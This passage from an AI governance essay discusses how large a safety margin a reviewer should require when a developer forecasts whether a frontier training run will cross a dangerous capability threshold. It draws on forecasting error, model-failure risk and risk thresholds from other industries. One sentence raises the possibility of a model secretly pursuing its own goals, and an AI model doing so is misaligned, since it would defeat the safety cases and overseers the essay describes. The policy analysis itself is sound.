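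The threshold of 190 is also an estimate. If its error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 5²), or 6.4. Even if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model's score exceeds the true threshold is then 8%.

### The chance that the method is wrong

All of these figures assume that the method will work about as well next time as it has before. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculated risk depends on an assumption of this kind. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance of a disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

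P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is hardly pessimistic, since they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

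In the worked example, X is the model crossing the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the forecasting method fails for this run, perhaps because a new training technique breaks the trend, and that the model then has a 30% chance of crossing. The total probability of crossing is 0.9 × 2.7% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 5.4%. More than half of that risk comes from the possibility that the method fails, which no backtest on earlier models can measure well.

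The 10% and the 30% are judgements, and a developer will be tempted to choose low numbers. The trends in index scores and in OpenAI's pretraining loss both broke between 2024 and 2026, so 10% isn't obviously too high. Even if a better forecast reduced the ordinary forecast error to zero, the total would still be 3%, the product of these two numbers.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 is an example of this kind of failure. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, was inert, but according to Ord and colleagues it contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

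The predicted range may have fairly estimated the uncertainty in the reactions the designers included, but it couldn't cover a reaction they left out. Bravo was also the first American test of a bomb with this fuel, so there was no earlier one to expose the mistake. A developer is in a similar position when it adds a new kind of training. A margin based on forecast errors for models with little reinforcement learning wouldn't have covered what reinforcement learning added to o3.

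Ord and colleagues divide such failures into three types, and a capability forecast can suffer from any of them. The calculation can be wrong, as it was in the Hoffmann team's fit. The model of the situation can leave something out, as it did at Castle Bravo. The background theory can also be wrong, for example if abilities stop following the measures that used to predict them.

Physicists' safety arguments about particle colliders show how hard it is to justify very small probabilities. An influential analysis put the risk that one collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. They filled it and their corrected estimate was even lower, but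 nobody knew that when the collider started. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle such risks, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A court would have good reason to ignore the exact figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly larger.

When an argument gives a very low probability for a risk, the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it.

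They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, appointing a "red team" to attack the assessment, and adding separate arguments for the same conclusion. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about black holes, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. A developer could likewise forecast from both its proxy runs and the trend in released models. But these two forecasts aren't very independent, since one new training method could make both too low. Strong security would be a better second argument, because it doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

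### How much risk to accept

The right margin also depends on how much risk the reviewer will accept. AI companies rarely state a figure for this and mostly use capability thresholds instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider a more direct approach, which is to set a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm. They regard such risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, but think risk estimates should inform decisions rather than settle them.

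Other industries have numerical standards. Under American aviation guidance, a failure likely to destroy a large aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operating a reactor. Engineers can support such figures with long records of how often individual parts fail, whereas a reviewer of a frontier training run can draw on perhaps a dozen earlier models.

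A reviewer also can't apply these figures directly to the chance of crossing a capability threshold, because a model that crosses it may never cause a catastrophe. Suppose the reviewer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a run, and a model above the threshold would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing one with the planned safeguards. The chance of crossing can then be as high as 1 in 100. With the nine past forecasts in the worked example, the developer's forecast could be up to 178. If weak security raised such a model's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10, the chance of crossing could be at most 1 in 1,000, and the highest acceptable forecast would fall to 172.

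Better safeguards would therefore be worth about 6 points on the index, or more than five months of progress at the usual rate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms. For any accepted level of risk and any level of a risk indicator, such as a capability score, the safeguards must have a minimum strength. It recommends stating the accepted level of risk as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of damage per year.

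The strictest standards would rule out almost any forecast. One example is the limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. With safeguards as good as in the first case above, the chance of crossing could be at most 1 in 100,000, and the forecast could be no higher than about 154. Nine past forecasts are too few to estimate such a small probability reliably, and the 3% from possible method failure is already far above the limit of 1 in 100,000. A developer held to that standard would need an argument that doesn't rest on its forecast.

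Companies' policies give a reviewer little basis for setting an error margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI 0% on whether it states the risk it accepts in fully quantitative terms. xAI's policy defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it refers only to a "non-trivial risk" of one and gives no probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that capability tests don't measure risk directly, and that there is still little guidance on how to estimate risk from their results.

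Some AI safety researchers want companies to make "high-assurance" safety cases for very powerful models, showing that the chance of an existential catastrophe is well below 1%. Others doubt that any company could do this within a few years, mainly because it would have to protect the model from the most capable governments and rule out that the model was secretly pursuing its own goals. They also doubt that a company that couldn't make the case would stop work for years, and some think a careful company shouldn't stop if less careful rivals would carry on.

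This disagreement is partly about what the review is for. A strict limit makes sense if the reviewer can stop every developer, but if it can only advise one of them, an honest estimate of 5% is more useful than a promise to meet a standard that the developer will abandon under pressure.

### Arguments for a smaller margin

A reviewer who demands a large margin will mostly refuse runs that would have been safe. In the worked example, even with the allowance for a failed method, about 94% of such models would stay below the threshold. Refusing them all would delay useful products and research, including research on safety.

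Koessler and colleagues treat choosing a margin as a balance between false alarms and missed dangers, which a reviewer can quantify. If wrongly approving a run is R times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the reviewer should approve only when the chance of crossing the threshold is below 1/(R + 1). With an R of 20, the limit is 4.8%, so the run in the example would be approved if the reviewer ignores the chance that the forecasting method fails (2.7%) but refused if the reviewer includes it (5.5%). With an R of 100, the limit is about 1%, and the run would be refused either way.

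The safety case also has protections besides the forecast. If tests and tolerance ranges at checkpoints would catch four out of five crossings before they could do harm, the 5.5% falls to 1.1%. A margin that ignored these protections would be partly guarding against danger they already catch.

### Arguments for a larger margin

Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for harms that would be impossible to undo, such as the theft of a model.

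Small risks also add up across runs. A reviewer who accepts a 1% chance of crossing the threshold on each of ten runs accepts a nearly 10% chance that at least one of them will cross it.

The developer also wants approval and chooses much of the evidence. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complains that almost none of the companies' policies address how much risk remains after all safeguards are in place. It invites companies that consider the remaining risk acceptable to publish numbers that others can criticise. MIRI expects superintelligence to end in disaster given current understanding, and it predicts that the companies' numbers would be poorly justified. A much more optimistic reviewer could still make the same request, since a developer that won't give a probability can't show that its margin is large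 enough.

A larger margin seems easier to justify when the model would be easy to steal, the step is large or the recipe is new, and a smaller one when a developer takes a modest step with a familiar recipe, good security and frequent tests. Forecast errors should also be smaller in the second case, so a reviewer who applied the same standard to everyone would still demand a smaller margin from that developer.

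### What a reviewer can ask for

- A forecast registered in advance. Before the run, the developer gives the reviewer a dated copy of the predicted scores, the prediction intervals and the exact conditions of each test, including the tools and number of attempts. It also states its own probability that the method will fail. Nobody can then adjust the forecast to fit the result, and each run adds one more error to a record that is currently far too short.
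- Backtests of the same method over the same distance. The developer reports every backtest it ran, including the bad ones, with the direction of each error and the share of results that fell inside the stated intervals. It counts forecasts of the same model or period as partly the same evidence.
- A fixed recipe. Bryant and Liu stress that a fitted curve holds for only one recipe, down to the batch size and the method for choosing settings. If the developer changes anything between the proxy runs and the large run except the scale, it should do new proxy runs or accept a wider margin.
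- A separate allowance for post-training. Backtests on released models already include the usual gains, so the allowance covers anything beyond them, such as a large increase in reinforcement learning. The developer adds it to the forecast before applying the margin. In the worked example, an allowance of 5 points would raise the forecast to 186 and the chance of crossing from 2.7% to 17%, even before counting the chance that the method fails.
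- A cap on the size of each step. The run should go no further beyond the last tested model than the developer's backtests reached. If they cover fivefold increases in effective compute, the developer stops at five times, tests the model thoroughly and makes a new forecast before continuing.
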